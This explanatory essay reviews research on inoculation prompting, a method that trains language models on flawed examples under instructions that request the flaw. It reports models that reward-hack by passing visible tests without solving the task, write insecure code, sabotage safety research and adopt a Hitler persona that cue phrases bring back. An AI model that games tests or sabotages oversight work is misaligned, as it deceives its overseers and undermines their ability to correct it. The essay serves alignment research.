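Developers can remove the bad examples only if they can find them, and the same examples may also teach something useful. In October 2025, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published an alternative to removal in two papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

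Suppose a developer has thousands of coding problems with solutions that cheat by returning the one value the visible test checks for. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. The developer adds an instruction to each request, asking for code that passes the given test and fails on everything else, but leaves the solutions unchanged. The developer trains the model on these pairs and then uses it without the instruction. The model cheats less than if it had been trained on the same solutions with the original requests.

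Tan and colleagues used a harmless example to show that the instruction can determine which of two habits a model learns. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals, under one of three system prompts. They then replaced the prompt with one that asked for concise answers.

| System prompt during training | Later answers in English capitals | Later answers in ordinary Spanish |
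|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The model had separated two habits that always appeared together in its training data, which contained no English in capitals and no Spanish without them. The separation was less complete without the request to be concise, when the model with the Spanish instruction used English capitals in only 35 per cent of its answers.

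### Why the instruction might work

Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising. In this kind of training, the penalty for each word of an example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If p is 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6, and if p is 0.9, it is about 0.1. An instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish words probable, so training does little to change the weights in a way that makes the model speak Spanish everywhere. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them.

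They also tested named characters, which comes close to announcing a part. They first trained a model to answer in German as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, and then trained it on German answers alone. When the system prompt for the German answers was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started answering in German as Bob too. When the prompt was "You are Alice", it still answered in Spanish as Bob. The Alice prompt didn't help a model that had never learned who she was. Naming a role seems to work only if the model already connects the role with the behaviour. Even then it may not work reliably, because the effect was weaker in a similar test where Alice spoke in capitals.

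In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe models as actors or authors and explain the effect by proposing that training on an example makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. An assistant that slips insecure code to someone who wanted help seems malicious, while one that writes it on request seems only to be following instructions. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

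The school play is a good analogy, but two results don't fit it well. One of Tan and colleagues' instructions told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This makes insecure code expected but not innocent, so the result fits the explanation based on surprise better, unless the model treats the malice as part of the role.

In the other result, GPT-4.1 picked up a preference for owls from training on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love them. It then named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Adding an instruction to love owls during training prevented this, and so did an instruction to hate owls, but an instruction to love birds did not. At least in this case, the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the instruction's meaning.

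### Tests with flawed training data

Wichers and colleagues tried the method in four settings. In the first, they trained Qwen 2 7B entirely on cheating solutions. With two of the four inoculation instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, probably because it can learn correct Python even from cheating answers. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as one not to write any C#, worked much worse. This suggests that the method doesn't work merely because the training prompt differs from the one used afterwards.

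The other settings used restaurant reviews that gave a high score whenever they mentioned ambiance, maths exercises that taught a model to tell users they were right, and rude but persuasive replies from Reddit. In each, a suitable instruction reduced the unwanted habit and mostly preserved the skill, but the wording mattered. In the maths exercises, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

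Wichers and colleagues recommend testing several instructions on the model before training and picking the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, instructions that brought out more of it also tended to inoculate better (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90), which supports the explanation based on surprise. The fifth case counts against it, because none of the instructions made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still inoculated it. One guess is that the model learned to follow instructions early in training, after which the cheating was no longer surprising.

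The method has drawbacks. It made two of six models more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to. A developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. The models that Tan and colleagues inoculated still wrote insecure code in ordinary use, though the instruction mostly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects.

The most practical evidence comes from Anthropic, where MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation cut this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Those tests left out the inoculation instruction, as ordinary use would, so they don't show how the model behaves when it is given a similar instruction again.

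### When something like the instruction comes back

Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the role of Hitler. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched his biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the researchers later asked the model its name and requested that format, it gave Hitler's name 31 per cent of the time.

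They then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, the persona almost disappeared in nine of them. When they restored it, those nine called themselves Hitler nearly every time, so inoculation had made things worse under that prompt. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, in up to 90 per cent of answers from some models and in none from others. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought it back too, even though it is the opposite instruction.

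The models' other behaviour changed less. On general questions, 6 per cent of the inoculated models' answers were misaligned without the instruction and 13 per cent with it, compared with 11 per cent for models without inoculation. A different instruction, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person might, suppressed the persona in every model, and only very similar wording brought it back. Two instructions are too few to show which result is typical.

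*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in instructions built around an invented word for a quarantine. After the model trained on risky advice, every similar cue the researchers tried raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often did too. The cues had made no difference before this training, so the training must have created the link.

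*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's activations under different prompts. The closer a prompt brought the model to its state under the original instruction, the more of the behaviour returned. Similarity between activations predicted this better than similarity between the prompts' texts. The finding is a correlation, but it might help developers find triggers they would never think of.

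Some kinds of training have smaller lasting effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. They then put the instruction back and asked the models general questions.

| Model | Wrong answers used in training | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | written by another model | 21.6% |
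| GPT-4.1 | written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | written by another model without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | written with reasoning, which the researchers removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | written with reasoning, which they kept | 3.1% |

For DeepSeek, the instruction described the wrong answers as something like a game. Dubiński and colleagues think the reasoning helped because it repeated the harmless explanation before each answer. Anthropic's model was also trained on its own attempts, with reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked so well there.

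Part of the benefit may have little to do with what the instruction means. Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a fixed sentence in training can tie whatever the model learns to that sentence, including things the developer wanted it to learn, so removing the sentence hides all of it. Rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next reduced this problem. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues also object to putting the same prompt on every example, which they blame for unexpected triggers and for weakening the trait the developer wants. Tan and colleagues seem to have become more cautious too. In their first title, they claimed that the method could "suppress" traits, but in the conference version of *Inoculation Prompting* they claim only that it can "reduce" their expression.

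### Declaring a role and leaving it

A psychodrama group also explains a behaviour before it happens. When Roy chooses a man to play his violent father, everyone knows that the shouting will be part of the role, so neither Roy nor the player has to conclude that the player is a bully. The closest practice to inoculation prompting is probably one actor's year of "pre-roleing".

Inoculation prompting somewhat resembles Moreno's work with the actress Barbara, who was aggressive on stage at his request and then calmer at home. But Barbara already had a temper, which Moreno hoped to cure. The models learned their bad behaviour from the training itself, and the instruction only limits how far it spreads.

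Declaring a role can also bring the behaviour back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained models on dangerous advice, including about extreme sports, and later told them to stay in character as Rex, a reckless BASE-jumping instructor. Role-play prompts like this made OLMo models more reckless than the original model, whether or not they had been inoculated. Inoculated Qwen and Gemma models, however, stayed less reckless than their originals.

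Inoculation prompting has no counterpart to the end of a psychodrama session, when the group closes the scene and de-roles its players. The instruction is absent the next time someone uses the model. The training contains no example in which the role ends and the assistant resumes, which may be one reason a stray phrase can bring the role back. People may have a mild version of the same problem, since the acting students in Zaria thought they had left their roles but still answered to their characters' names.

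The triggers with opposite meanings raise a question about de-roling. "I am no longer your mother" names the role the player is leaving, and in some models a sentence like that would bring the role back. There is no evidence that people react this way, and Scott understands what "no longer" means. Still, the trial with hired patients could include a group who de-role by giving only their own names.

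Developers can add an exit from a role by training the model again. Dubiński and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had been trained to write insecure code without inoculation, then trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. Almost all its answers on the usual tests were then harmless. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code format, 0.41 per cent were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. A developer who ran only the usual tests would have missed this small remainder.

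*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes something closer to de-roling. The researchers start with an inoculated model, put the old instruction back, and train the model to answer as it would have without that instruction. The model thus practises answering as the assistant when given the cue for the part. A forum post, *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, proposes the same kind of repair. However, developers can only train with cues they have thought of, and few would have thought of a request to be funny.
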